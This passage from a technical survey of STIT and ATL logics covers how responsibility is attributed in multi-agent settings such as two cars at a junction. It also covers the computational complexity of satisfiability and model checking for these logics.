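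A developer who states the requirement as a duty must also decide how to treat luck. Under ⊙[a cstit: X in-scope], an agent that uses the shortcut violates its duty whether or not anyone has redirected the shortcut. Under the refraining form, ⊙[a cstit: ¬[a dstit: X ¬in-scope]], the agent never violates its duty by using the shortcut, because leaving the folder always depends on the other program as well. If the duty is derived from the agent's rewards, and the rewards favour the quicker route through the shortcut, the agent may not have the first duty. A developer who regards the scope as non-negotiable should therefore state it as a rule rather than expect it to follow from the rewards.

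## Knowledge and responsibility: is guaranteeing an outcome the right notion of agency?

When both cars go at q0, they together see to it that they collide, but neither does so alone. An investigator usually wants to know about the individual cars. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a group can be held responsible but none of its members can. At the junction, the gap closes if the investigator asks who could have *prevented* the collision, because either car could have yielded.

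### Guaranteeing and preventing

STIT can express both notions:

- α guaranteed the collision: [α cstit: X collision].
- α could have prevented the collision: X collision ∧ ◇[α cstit: X ¬collision].

At m0/hc, α did not guarantee the collision but could have prevented it. ATL cannot express the guarantee, but it can express the ability to prevent the collision, as ⟨⟨α⟩⟩X ¬collision. An ATL checker and a log of whether a collision followed are therefore enough to find out who could have prevented an accident. Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, define blame this way, calling a coalition blamable for a statement if the statement is true and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it.

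To be blamable in this sense, α must have had a choice that works whatever β does. A weaker test holds β's choice fixed and asks whether α could have avoided the outcome by choosing differently. With two cars and no chance, this is so exactly when β's choice does not guarantee the outcome:

X collision ∧ ¬[β cstit: X collision].

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) applies this test to whole strategies instead of single moves. It illustrates the test with an accuser in court who tells an agent that the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had followed a certain other strategy. The accuser has to know which strategies everyone else was following, and the paper acknowledges that this is a very strong demand, particularly when some of the agents are human.

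On hc, the answers depend on which fact one asks about:

| What is true after both cars go | Did α guarantee it? | Could α have guaranteed the opposite? | Could α have avoided it, given that β went? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cars have collided | no | yes | yes |
| the cars are no longer waiting | yes | no | no |
| β has not passed | yes | no | yes |

The collision happened only because both cars went, so neither car alone guaranteed it, and either could have prevented it by staying put. Ending the wait required only one car to go. Since both went, each guaranteed that the wait would end, and neither alone could have prevented it. Basing responsibility on the ability to prevent an outcome, rather than on guaranteeing it, therefore closes the responsibility gap for outcomes like the collision but leaves no car individually responsible for outcomes like the end of the wait.

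*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca 2023) combines the two notions. An agent is *actively* responsible for φ if it guaranteed φ and could have guaranteed ¬φ. It is *passively* responsible if φ is true and it could have guaranteed ¬φ. Both definitions require the ability to prevent φ because of a principle, discussed by Harry Frankfurt, that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. On this account α is passively responsible for the collision. But it is neither actively nor passively responsible for keeping β from passing, although it blocked β's way, because it could not have guaranteed that β would pass. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this requirement makes the theory lenient towards blameworthy agents. In place of this ability, the deliberative operator requires only that the outcome was not settled, so α does deliberatively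 see to it that β does not pass.

Naumov and Tao later proved, in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games* (2021) and *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (2023), that one can define being blamable in terms of seeing to it, but not the reverse. The junction example suggests why the reverse fails. If β yields, there is no collision whether α yields or goes, but α sees to this only by yielding. Whether α is blamable for an outcome depends on whether it occurred and on what α could have done at m0, and here both are the same whichever move α makes.

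### Facilitating a crash between two other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the logic of refraining to criticise RSS. Under RSS, a car only has to avoid accidents that involve it. They object that a driver can also be at fault for an accident between two other cars. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, so that a third car runs into the second.

Let φ mean that there is an accident between two other cars. They read [α dstit: φ] as "α facilitates the accident", and [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]] as "α refrains from facilitating it". According to them, RSS allows α to refrain from refraining. But refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

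[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] ↔ [α dstit: φ].

They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents.

Refraining from refraining from φ is indeed equivalent to deliberately seeing to φ. An agent refrains from something when it could do it but does not. Suppose α refrains from refraining from φ. Then it could have refrained from φ, so it was able to see to φ. Since it is not refraining from φ, it does see to φ. Conversely, suppose α deliberately sees to φ. Then φ was not settled, so α had another choice that did not guarantee φ, and with that choice it would have refrained from φ. So α could have refrained from φ but does not, which means that it refrains from refraining from φ.

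The argument's weak point is that it reads dstit as "facilitates". Suppose α brakes, β follows α, and γ follows β. If γ can still avoid hitting β after α has braked, α's braking does not guarantee a crash, so α does not see to one. α also cannot refrain from seeing to a crash, because it never had the ability to see to one. Both sides of the equivalence are then false, and the argument does not apply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid this by stipulating that φ is an accident that α *can* facilitate, in their sense of guaranteeing it. The stipulation fits a case where γ is already too close to stop. In an ordinary pile-up, where a more careful driver could have avoided the crash, the braking car contributes to the crash without guaranteeing it.

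The argument does not depend on double refraining either. In their logic a permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so if α has no duty to refrain from facilitating, it is permitted to facilitate. But a gap in the RSS rules does not show that α has no such duty. If duties come from values, and accidents between other cars lower the value of a history, α may still have one.

The notion of what α could have prevented fits the pile-up better. Because β reacts to the braking, one has to hold the other cars' strategies fixed and not just their moves:

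F crash ∧ ¬[{β, γ} sstit]F crash.

If β's strategy is to brake hard when α does, and γ's strategy is to follow closely, the formula is true, because there would have been no crash if α had not braked.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) calls this *causal* responsibility and contrasts it with *strategic* responsibility, which requires that at some point the agent could have guaranteed, given what it knew, that the event would not occur. If β could have avoided the crash by braking gently and γ by keeping its distance, all three cars are causally responsible. Only γ is strategically responsible, because α and β could not have stopped γ from running into β. This agrees with RSS, which puts the duty on the car behind. The dispute over RSS is therefore about which kind of responsibility a driving rule should be based on, and the equivalence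 about refraining does not settle that. Causal responsibility alone would be a poor basis, because α would be just as responsible if it had braked for a child.

### Knowing which move is safe

An agent may be able to prevent an accident without knowing how. *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) gives the example of a truck whose brakes have failed and which approaches an intersection at the same time as a car. The car can avoid a collision only by accelerating if the truck is slow, and only by slowing down if the truck is fast. The car's driver knows this but cannot tell how fast the truck is. She slows down, the truck turns out to be slow, and the vehicles collide.

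By the simple test the driver is blamable, since accelerating would have prevented the collision. Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would find her responsible. They therefore count an agent as blamable only if it had a single action that would have prevented the outcome in every situation it could not distinguish from the actual one. The driver had no such action. A self-driving car that had received the truck's exact speed by radio would have had one, and would be blamable if it slowed down.

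Epistemic STIT expresses the difference with an operator K, where Kφ is true if φ holds at every moment-history pair that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The driver c is in the same position as the agent who bets on the covered coin in Horty and Pacuit's example. The formula K◇[c cstit: X ¬collision] is true because she knows that she has a move that prevents the collision, but ◇K[c cstit: X ¬collision] is false because she has no move that she would know prevents it.

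Ramírez Abarca's logic also has an axiom that agents know only what they themselves bring about, so Kφ implies [α cstit: φ]. When both cars go at the junction, neither can know that they will collide, because neither guarantees it. This is reasonable, since neither has seen the other's move. It also means that an agent in this logic cannot *knowingly* cause harm that depends on someone else's simultaneous choice, and can at most knowingly fail to prevent it. What an agent knows also changes once everyone has chosen, so *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) distinguishes four kinds of knowledge: *ex ante*, *ex interim*, *ex post* and know-how. After the collision α knows that going led to it, but an investigator should judge α by what it knew when it chose.

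Users of ATL deal with ignorance by restricting the strategies. A *uniform* strategy prescribes the same move in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. The driver of the car cannot use the strategy "accelerate if the truck is slow, otherwise slow down", because it is not uniform. (Finding uniform strategies is hard both in theory and in practice, as Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019), in *STV*, point out.)

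Requiring a uniform strategy is not enough to clear the driver, because "always accelerate" is uniform and would have prevented the collision with the slow truck. Yazdanpanah and colleagues hold a group responsible if it had a uniform strategy that avoids the outcome from the *actual* state, so the driver is responsible by their definition. Baier and colleagues criticise this. Their definition of strategic responsibility requires a strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible, which clears the driver, as Naumov and Tao's definition does. She remains causally responsible. An engineer who specifies abilities under imperfect information must also decide whether a strategy only has to work from the actual state or has to work from every state the agent considers possible, so that the agent can rely on it.

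Even requiring an agent to know its strategy can go wrong when decisions take several steps. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) rejects the obvious way to add this requirement to a definition of responsibility. In its counterexample, an agent knows how to reach a result, but she reaches it by making a choice that puts her in a state of confusion. A robot might face this on a route through a tunnel where it loses its position signal. If it plans the whole route before entering, it can know how to get through even though it won't know where it is when it is halfway.

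### Who is responsible for the collision?

Yazdanpanah and colleagues also require a responsible group to be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it could also have avoided the outcome. In their main example, community leaders N and E can put 1 and 3 grams of poison, respectively, in a king's wine, and W and S can then add 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of one substance neutralises a gram of the other, and 4 grams of either are fatal. All four leaders add their doses, and the king dies of the excess antidote. No leader alone could have guaranteed his survival. The responsible groups are N with S, E with S, W with S, and N, E and W together. N and W are not responsible as a pair, because if they hold back their doses and E does too, S's antidote is fatal.

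Yazdanpanah and colleagues and Baier and colleagues both start from the Shapley value to divide responsibility among individuals. If agents join a group one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which that agent's arrival first makes the group able to prevent the outcome. For the king's death, the values computed from the four responsible groups are one half for S and one sixth for each of the others.

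When the cars collide, either car could have prevented it, so each bears half the responsibility. Each also bears half the responsibility for ending the wait, which neither could have prevented alone. The shares therefore don't distinguish an outcome that one car could have prevented from one that only both together could have, whereas the groups able to prevent each outcome do. Baier and colleagues intend the shares only for comparing agents within one game.

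The accounts give these verdicts on the collision, assuming that both cars know the rules of the junction:

| Account | Is α responsible? | Is β? | Are α and β as a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIT: guaranteed the collision | no | no | yes |
| Naumov and Tao: could have prevented it | yes | yes | yes |
| Yazdanpanah and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Baier and colleagues, strategic or causal | yes | yes | no |

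Minimality reverses STIT's verdicts in the last two rows. Naumov and Tao do not require minimality, so they count any group that includes a blamable agent as blamable too.

Responsibility before the event is easier to check. Baier and colleagues call a group *forward* responsible if it has a strategy that rules out the event on every play and no smaller group has one. With full information, this means that ATL's ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬collision holds for a minimal group A. They prove that, if players remember their own moves and observations, a group with such a strategy contains a strategically responsible group after every play on which the event occurs. A designer can therefore rule out strategic responsibility gaps after accidents by checking in advance that some group has a strategy to prevent them.

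STIT's verdict has a gap because the cars move simultaneously. Suppose instead that agents move one at a time and chance plays no part. If an outcome that was open at first becomes certain, the last agent to choose while another result was still possible guaranteed it. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a road accident has three victims, and four bystanders arrive one by one. Each can help one victim. The first and third help, while the second and fourth do not. When the fourth refuses, one victim still needs help, so the refusal guarantees a death. The fourth is also the only bystander who is strategically responsible.

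For the same reason, whether a car sees to the collision in STIT depends on how the engineer models the timing. If α moves first in the model and β moves second without seeing α's choice, then β alone sees to the collision, although the cars are in the same position as before. Strategic responsibility does not change, because each car could still have guaranteed safety by yielding.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) requires that the agent could guarantee the outcome from the start of the game and kept that ability throughout, so a decisive last move is not enough. In its example, a governor may free a prisoner if a board recommends it. When the board recommends clemency and the governor grants it, his choice secures the prisoner's freedom, but he is not responsible for it in this sense because the board could have refused at the start. In the collision, neither car could ever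 guarantee a crash, so this notion leaves the same gap as STIT's.

### Intention, duty and luck

Being able to prevent a collision does not make a car blameworthy, since another car may have had the duty to yield. Ramírez Abarca therefore adds knowledge, intention and obligation. The grades come from Broersen's 2011 study of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" of criminal law. For an omission they are:

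- Causal: φ is true and the agent could have prevented it.
- Informational: the agent also knew that it was not preventing φ, and had a choice by which it would knowingly have prevented φ.
- Motivational: the agent also intended not to prevent φ.

The driver who misjudged the truck bears only the causal grade of responsibility. If a car goes at the junction and a collision follows, the car bears the informational grade, because it knew that yielding was safe and that going was not.

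The motivational grade includes too much because, in Ramírez Abarca's logic, an agent that intends something also intends whatever it knows to follow from it. A car that intends to go therefore intends not to prevent a collision, even if it hopes that the other car will yield. This puts a reckless driver in the same grade as one who wants to crash. One could separate them by asking whether the agent intended the collision itself.

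The theory then compares the conduct with two kinds of duty. An *objective* ought depends on the actual situation, and a *subjective* ought on every situation the agent cannot rule out. The driver objectively ought to have accelerated, but subjectively had no duty to do so. At the junction, with the values 4, 2, 3 and 0, both cars have both kinds of duty to ensure there is no collision, and both are to blame when they go. If α's passing is worth 5, α has no such duty but β still does, so only β is to blame, even though the collision and the cars' knowledge and abilities are the same.

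All these accounts treat knowledge as all or nothing. A driver who is 99 per cent sure that the truck is slow, and slows down anyway, is not blamable under Naumov and Tao's definition, because accelerating might have failed. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) replaces knowledge with degrees of belief, measured by the probability the agent gives to the cases where a statement is true. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic with operators for probability, strategic power, time and knowledge, and uses it to express several notions of group responsibility. The paper proves that satisfiability is decidable and gives an efficient procedure for model checking.

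α takes the same risk when it goes and β yields as when both cars go. There is no collision to be responsible for, but α has still refrained from ensuring safety. Guaranteeing an outcome is therefore a poor test of who caused a collision, but a good test of whether a car took enough care, because that doesn't depend on what the other car does. An engineer can require a controller to guarantee safety and, when investigating an accident, ask whether a car could have prevented it.

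### What groups bring about

In STIT, if a group sees to an outcome, so does every larger group that contains it. So when α and β collide, the group of α, β and a watching pedestrian also sees to the collision. In some other theories of joint agency, if a group brings something about, no larger group does. Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, rejects both rules, because one group's responsibility does not by itself determine whether a larger or smaller group is responsible.

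Troquard starts from a logic of "bringing it about". Eᵢφ means that agent i brings about φ, and Aᵢφ means that i tries to. As in STIT, whatever an agent brings about is true. Unlike Chellas's operator, E never applies to a tautology. The logic does not define E by choices that guarantee outcomes. It only lays down a few axioms, and Troquard then defines what it is for i to help j successfully:

[i : j]φ = Eᵢ(Aⱼφ → φ) ∧ Aⱼφ.

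Agent i helps j achieve φ if j tries to achieve φ and i brings it about that φ is true if j tries. This can happen even when neither of them brings about φ alone. A group brings about φ if its members help one another in a suitable pattern, which the designer of the system specifies and which must involve every member. For three people lifting a piano, the pattern is that each helps the other two. If all three try and each makes sure that the others' attempts succeed, they bring it about together that the piano is lifted.

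At the junction, suppose α tries to pass and β yields. By yielding, β brings it about that α passes if it tries, so β helps α, and the two together bring about α's passing. STIT gives the same result. The pedestrian helped nobody, so the pedestrian is not part of the group. When both cars go, the pair brings about the collision in STIT but not in Troquard's logic, because neither car is trying to collide and so neither can help the other do so. Troquard's result is useful to a court deciding whether two drivers acted together, but not to an investigator who wants to know why the accident happened.

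Under the definition of help, "facilitating an accident" can also mean helping someone who is trying to cause one. If γ wants to hit β to claim on the insurance, and α brakes so that the attempt succeeds, α has helped γ. In an ordinary pile-up nobody is trying to crash, so nobody facilitates the crash in this sense.

Troquard reduces every statement about groups to statements about single agents, which makes the logic decidable. But a concurrent game structure records only moves and their results, not what anyone is trying to achieve. To apply the logic to a controller, an engineer would have to add this information, for example by counting the planner's current goal as what the car is trying to bring about, but a learned policy may have no explicit goal.

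## What the checking costs

In STIT, satisfiability costs far more than model checking. Once a specification mentions groups, no algorithm can decide in every case whether it is consistent. Yet an algorithm can check the same specification on a finite game structure, at about the cost of checking CTL*. (CTL* is the standard branching-time logic that combines LTL's operators freely with "on every computation" and "on some computation".)

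### Complexity classes

Computer scientists measure cost by how fast the time or memory grows with the size n of the input. For satisfiability the input is a formula, and for model checking it is a formula and a structure. From cheapest to most expensive, the classes are:

- *Polynomial time*: the time grows like n² or another fixed power of n.
- *NP*: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, although finding one may take much longer.
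- *PSPACE*: the memory grows polynomially, but the time may grow exponentially.
- *EXPTIME*: the time grows like 2ⁿ.
- *NEXPTIME*: an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time.
- *2EXPTIME*: the time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.
- *Non-elementary*: no fixed stack of exponentials is high enough to bound the time.
- *Undecidable*: no algorithm gives the right answer for every input.

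For n = 10, n² is 100, 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. A problem is *hard* for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

These are worst cases. Checking ATL* can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, but for any fixed formula the time is polynomial in the size of the model. This matters because requirements are usually short and models large.

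### The costs side by side

*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) established the complexity of satisfiability for individual agents without time. François Schwarzentruber later found that adding "next" does not change the complexity class. *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, 2008) covers groups, and Boudou and Lorini cover individuals with the full set of temporal operators. *On satisfiability in ATL with strategy contexts*, by Troquard and Walther, gives the satisfiability result for that logic. Mogavero and his co-authors proved the results for SL in *Reasoning about Strategies* and a companion paper on model checking.

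The entries for STIT model checking follow from Boudou and Lorini's truth conditions by a labelling argument, but this result does not seem to have been published as a theorem.

| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking on a finite model |
|---|---|---|
| STIT for individuals, without time | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for more (Balbiani and colleagues, Theorems 6 and 5) | polynomial time (labelling) |
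| STIT for individuals, with X only | NEXPTIME-complete (Schwarzentruber, cited by Boudou and Lorini) | at most PSPACE (labelling) |
| STIT for individuals, with X and U | 2EXPTIME-complete (Boudou and Lorini, Theorem 9.5) | PSPACE-complete (labelling) |
| STIT for groups, more than two agents, with X and U | undecidable, even without time (Herzig and Schwarzentruber, Theorems 20 and 21) | PSPACE-complete (labelling) |
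| ATL | EXPTIME-complete (cited by Herzig and Schwarzentruber) | polynomial time (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman) |
| ATL* | 2EXPTIME-complete (cited by Herzig and Schwarzentruber) | 2EXPTIME-complete (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman) |
| ATL with strategy contexts | undecidable (Troquard and Walther) | decidable, between 2EXPTIME-hard and non-elementary (cited by Troquard and Walther) |
| SL, one-goal fragment | 2EXPTIME-complete (Mogavero and colleagues) | 2EXPTIME-complete (Mogavero and colleagues) |
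| SL | undecidable (Mogavero and colleagues) | decidable, non-elementary (Mogavero and colleagues) |

The entries for ATL and SL assume that agents see the whole state.

### Why groups make satisfiability undecidable

If we ignore time, we can treat the histories through a moment as the cells of a table, with a row for each choice of α and a column for each choice of β. Then [α cstit: φ] is true at a cell if φ is true throughout its row, and [β cstit: φ] is true if φ is true throughout its column. Moving along a row and then along a column reaches any cell, so □φ is equivalent to [α cstit: [β cstit: φ]]. Balbiani and colleagues use this equivalence to remove □ from the language whenever there are at least two agents. With two agents, the result is S5², a decidable logic of rows and columns.

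If the road is added as a third agent, the table becomes a block. Fixing α's choice leaves a layer of the block, because β's choice and the road's can both vary. Fixing both α's and β's choices leaves only a line. With two-member groups, formulas can quantify along lines in all three directions. The logic of such lines is S5³, which Roger Maddux proved undecidable. Operators for individuals quantify only over layers. STIT for three individuals is decidable even though S5³ is not, which Balbiani and colleagues call intriguing.

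The line operators are enough to define all the others except the one for all agents together. For instance,

[α cstit: φ] ↔ [{α, road} cstit: [{α, β} cstit: φ]],

because moving along β's line and then along the road's line covers α's layer. To complete the reduction, Herzig and Schwarzentruber have to deal with one mismatch. A cell of S5³ is a single world, whereas a joint choice in STIT may leave several histories open. They add a clause requiring that all the agents together guarantee every atomic proposition that is true. Histories in the same joint choice then agree on all atomic propositions and can be merged into one cell.

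Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, points out that group STIT can encode the problem of deciding whether copies of a given set of square tiles with coloured edges can cover an infinite plane so that touching edges match. No algorithm can solve this problem for every set of tiles, so no algorithm can decide group STIT.

The result carries over to STIT with time. In Boudou and Lorini's models, an atomic proposition depends only on the moment, so agents cannot affect its present truth. Boudou and Lorini therefore replace each p with Xp, which does depend on the agents' choices. They add that groups of two are enough for undecidability, so an engineer who models the road as an agent and writes requirements about what the two cars guarantee together is using an undecidable language. A program may still find the contradiction in a particular specification, but no program can do so for all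 specifications. Group STIT also has no finite list of axioms from which every valid formula follows.

### Satisfiability for individuals

For STIT logic with individual agents and no temporal operators, Balbiani and colleagues show that a satisfiable formula of length n has a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds. An algorithm can guess such a model and check it, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME.

The same complexity applies to dstit, provided the translation into cstit stays short. Balbiani and colleagues keep it short by giving every subformula a new atomic proposition as its name and adding a clause that defines it. Directly replacing [α dstit: φ] with [α cstit: φ] ∧ ¬□φ would duplicate φ each time, so ten nested operators would produce 2¹⁰ copies of the innermost formula.

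With time, a satisfiable formula may need an infinite tree, and Boudou and Lorini use automata that read such trees. Call a *type* a set of subformulas that could be true together at one moment on one history. At each moment the tree carries a label that lists:

- the types that occur on the histories through that moment;
- for each agent, which of those types belong to the same choice;
- one designated type, which marks a history to follow.

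Types in the same choice of α must agree on every formula [α cstit: φ], and if such a formula is false, some type in that choice must lack φ. The choices must also be independent. There are exponentially many types and therefore doubly exponentially many labels.

The automaton then checks three things. First, the tree must have a branch for each type in a label. Second, whenever φ U ψ is true on a designated history, ψ must eventually become true there. The third condition covers all the other branches. At the junction, every moment of waiting has a history on which α eventually passes. On the branch where the cars wait forever, one could therefore choose a type containing "α eventually passes" at every moment, and each step would look correct even though α never passes. To rule this out, the automaton requires that every branch also have a sequence of types, with the same atomic propositions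 and stit formulas, in which nothing is put off forever. Here it is the sequence in which "α eventually passes" is false throughout.

This third check takes most of the computation. The automaton has to guess the alternative sequence, and a standard construction must remove the guessing before the automaton can run on all branches of a tree. The resulting automaton has doubly exponentially many states s and exponentially many acceptance conditions p. Testing whether it accepts any tree takes time (s·p)^O(p), which is still doubly exponential. The logic contains CTL*, whose satisfiability problem is 2EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Adding individual agency to CTL* therefore leaves satisfiability in the same complexity class. The theorem allows non-deterministic structures, so a specification that passes the test could have no deterministic model.

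### Model checking by labelling states and moves

Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'*, call model checking on standard STIT models unfeasible, because the trees are infinite. This is a fair objection to using a tree as the input. But Boudou and Lorini evaluate the same formulas on game structures, which can be finite. On these, the truth of [J cstit: φ] depends only on the present state and the present moves of J's members. A checker can therefore proceed as follows:

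1. It forms all pairs of a state q and a joint move available there. It links one pair to another if the first pair's move can lead to the second pair's state. The paths through the pairs are then exactly the histories of the structure.
2. It takes an innermost formula [J cstit: ψ], where ψ contains only temporal and Boolean operators. With an ordinary LTL algorithm, it finds the pairs from which ψ is true on every path.
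3. It labels a pair with [J cstit: ψ] if all pairs with the same state and the same moves by J's members passed step 2.
4. It treats the label as a new atomic proposition and moves outwards to the next stit operator.

The operator □ is [J cstit: ...] with J empty, and [J dstit: ψ] holds where [J cstit: ψ] holds and □ψ does not. Since a history is infinite, the usual task is to check whether the whole formula is true on every history from the initial state.

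There are never more pairs than transitions, so step 1 does not enlarge the problem much. Step 2 takes the most computation, because LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. If every temporal operator stands directly under a stit operator, as in [α cstit: X ¬collision], the CTL algorithm suffices and the whole check takes polynomial time. Groups cause no difficulty at any step, because the checker examines one given structure instead of searching through all possible ones.

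The two-car structure has seven pairs, four at q0 and one for each final state. Consider the requirement that α deliberately see to its safety in every round:

G(waiting → [α dstit: X ¬collision]).

| Pair | X ¬collision on every path? | [α cstit: X ¬collision] | [α dstit: X ¬collision] |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0, both yield | yes | yes | yes |
| q0, α goes, β yields | yes | no | no |
| q0, α yields, β goes | yes | yes | yes |
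| q0, both go | no | no | no |
| qα | yes | yes | no |
| qβ | yes | yes | no |
| qc | no | no | no |

The requirement fails on any history on which α goes. To check a controller that always yields, the engineer first labels the model, then keeps only the pairs in which α yields. The requirement is true on every remaining path from q0, so the controller passes. The order matters because deleting α's move "go" before the labelling makes a collision impossible. α's yielding then no longer deliberately prevents one, and the requirement fails. Labelling first keeps the alternatives that the controller does not use, so one model is enough where ATL needed two.

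Existing software can do most of this. In a symbolic model checker, the moves become variables alongside the state variables. Step 3 then quantifies over the move variables of the agents outside J, which is a standard operation on binary decision diagrams.

Size is still a problem, since ten cars with two moves each have 1,024 joint moves in every state, and twenty have over a million. Engineers therefore describe systems with short programs instead of listing transitions. Boudou and Lorini report that ATL model checking goes from polynomial time to EXPTIME-complete when the input is such a program, while satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete either way. They planned to find out whether STIT behaves similarly.

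### Control and attempt

Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin solve the problem of infinite trees by generating them from a compact description. Their logic has group versions of cstit and dstit and the temporal operators X and G. A state records the facts, which agents control each fact, and which agents attempt to change it. If an agent attempts to change a fact it controls, the fact changes at the next step. Agents can also control who controls a fact and who attempts to change it. In one example, agent 1 controls the heating and agent 2 controls the window, but agent 1 can also make agent 2 try to change the window. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete (Proposition 8).

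The compactness limits how the junction can be modelled. In this logic, whenever a basic fact becomes true, some single agent saw to it. If "collision" were a basic fact, one of the cars would have caused the crash alone. The modeller must instead treat "α is in the junction" and "β is in the junction" as the basic facts and define a collision as both being true. The initial state must also include later decisions, as attempts to change what one will attempt. A finite description contains only finitely many relevant attempts and so generates finitely many histories. It can represent any fixed number of rounds of waiting, but not an encounter in which the cars may go on choosing without limit.

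### What strategies add to the cost

The labelling argument does not cover strategic stit, because even a small structure has infinitely many strategies with memory. Troquard and Walther show that ATL with strategy contexts can define the operator, and in *ATL with contexts* they suggest this logic as a common framework for verifying time, ability, strategies and agency. Any checker for the logic can also check strategic stit, but the complexity may be non-elementary. If strategies may depend only on the current state, there are finitely many, and a checker can try them one at a time without using much space.

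Troquard and Walther prove that satisfiability is undecidable even when strategies are restricted to memoryless ones, again by a reduction from the logic behind group STIT. They also identify a fragment whose satisfiability is decidable in exponential time. Its formulas can express that an agent has a strategy with some property, but not that all of the agent's strategies have it.

Model checking SL gets harder with each alternation between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". A checker can represent a strategy as an infinite tree with a move at every finite sequence of states, and build an automaton that accepts exactly the strategies that make a formula true. To handle ∃x, it lets the automaton guess x. To handle ∀y, it rewrites the quantifier as ¬∃y¬, so it must complement an automaton that guesses. The original accepts if one guess works, so the complement must track all guesses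 at once, which can make it exponentially larger. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind need no complement between them. If each complement raises 2 to the power of the automaton's size, three of them take a size of 3 to 8, then 256, then a number with 78 digits.

In the one-goal fragment, each block of quantifiers is followed by a single list of bindings and one temporal goal, as in ∃x∀y(α, x)(β, y)F α-has-passed. Only one play matters at a time, so the checker can settle the strategies' moves round by round, as in a game, without considering the moves they prescribe elsewhere in the tree. The requirement that two cars with the same program get across belongs to this fragment. The formula for a Nash equilibrium does not, because it compares the actual play with what would happen if a car changed its strategy. But that formula has only one quantifier alternation, and Chatterjee and colleagues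 show that such formulas can be checked in time polynomial in the size of the game. "Non-elementary" is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to check for an equilibrium, where the formula is short and the game is large.

Imperfect information is a more serious obstacle. If agents remember what they have observed and the members of a group observe different things, ATL model checking is undecidable, as Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman reported. For a single agent, a checker can track the set of states the agent considers possible. For several agents, it would also have to track what each knows about the others' observations, which can grow without limit. If strategies are memoryless, a checker can guess one and verify it in polynomial time, so checking a single ATL operator is in NP.

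Checking knowledge about a single move takes much less computation. An example is the formula ◇K[c cstit: X ¬collision] for the driver who cannot tell how fast the truck is. If the engineer specifies which pairs of a state and a joint move look the same to the driver, K becomes another quantifier over pairs. The labelling method then applies unchanged, because the formula requires one safe move rather than a strategy.

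### Proofs and countermodels

An engineer may want to know whether one duty follows from others, without reference to a particular model, and to see the reasoning. In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded proof rules for Horty's deontic STIT in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs. Lyon and van Berkel point out that a user could verify a proof this way, but that the work included no search procedure guaranteed to stop and no explanation when a search failed.

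In 2024 Lyon and van Berkel gave a procedure that always stops and returns either a proof or a countermodel. It covers the dominance ought at a single moment, without temporal operators. The procedure works backwards from a formula by assuming that the formula is false at some world and adding whatever other worlds this requires. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the steps form a proof. Because the rules can keep adding new worlds, the procedure also checks for loops.

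A claim about the junction shows the idea. Whenever there is no collision there, at least one car sees to it. Is this a law of STIT? Let p mean "no collision next" and treat it as atomic:

p → ([α cstit: p] ∨ [β cstit: p]).

Suppose that this is false at a world w. Then p is true at w, and neither α nor β guarantees it. So p is false at some world u in α's choice at w, and at some world v in β's choice at w. By independence, α's choice at v and β's choice at u share a world t. Nothing determines whether p is true at t, and no contradiction arises, so the search ends with a countermodel of four worlds. The two cyclists, Jade and Kai, are an example. At w both keep left and pass safely, at u and v only one keeps left and they collide, and at t both keep right. The claim holds at the junction because yielding is safe whatever the other car does, but an engineer who relied on it for the cyclists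 would be wrong.

Lyon and van Berkel apply the procedure to three tasks: finding an agent's duties in a given situation, checking whether a choice complies with them, and checking whether the agent can still fulfil them all together. They acknowledge that these methods may be too slow for real-time decisions. The problem is NEXPTIME-hard with two or more agents, so for a car, the methods would have to run at the design stage or after an accident.

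Software for STIT is far behind software for ATL. ATL has Mocha and MCMAS, while STIT has the Athena encoding and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's checker for obligations. Lyon and van Berkel wrote in 2024 that automated tools for normative reasoning "have yet to be satisfactorily developed for modal logics of agency". For STIT without strategies or obligations, a translator that adds moves to the state and passes the result to an existing temporal-logic checker would close much of the gap. A general consistency checker for STIT with groups, however, is impossible.
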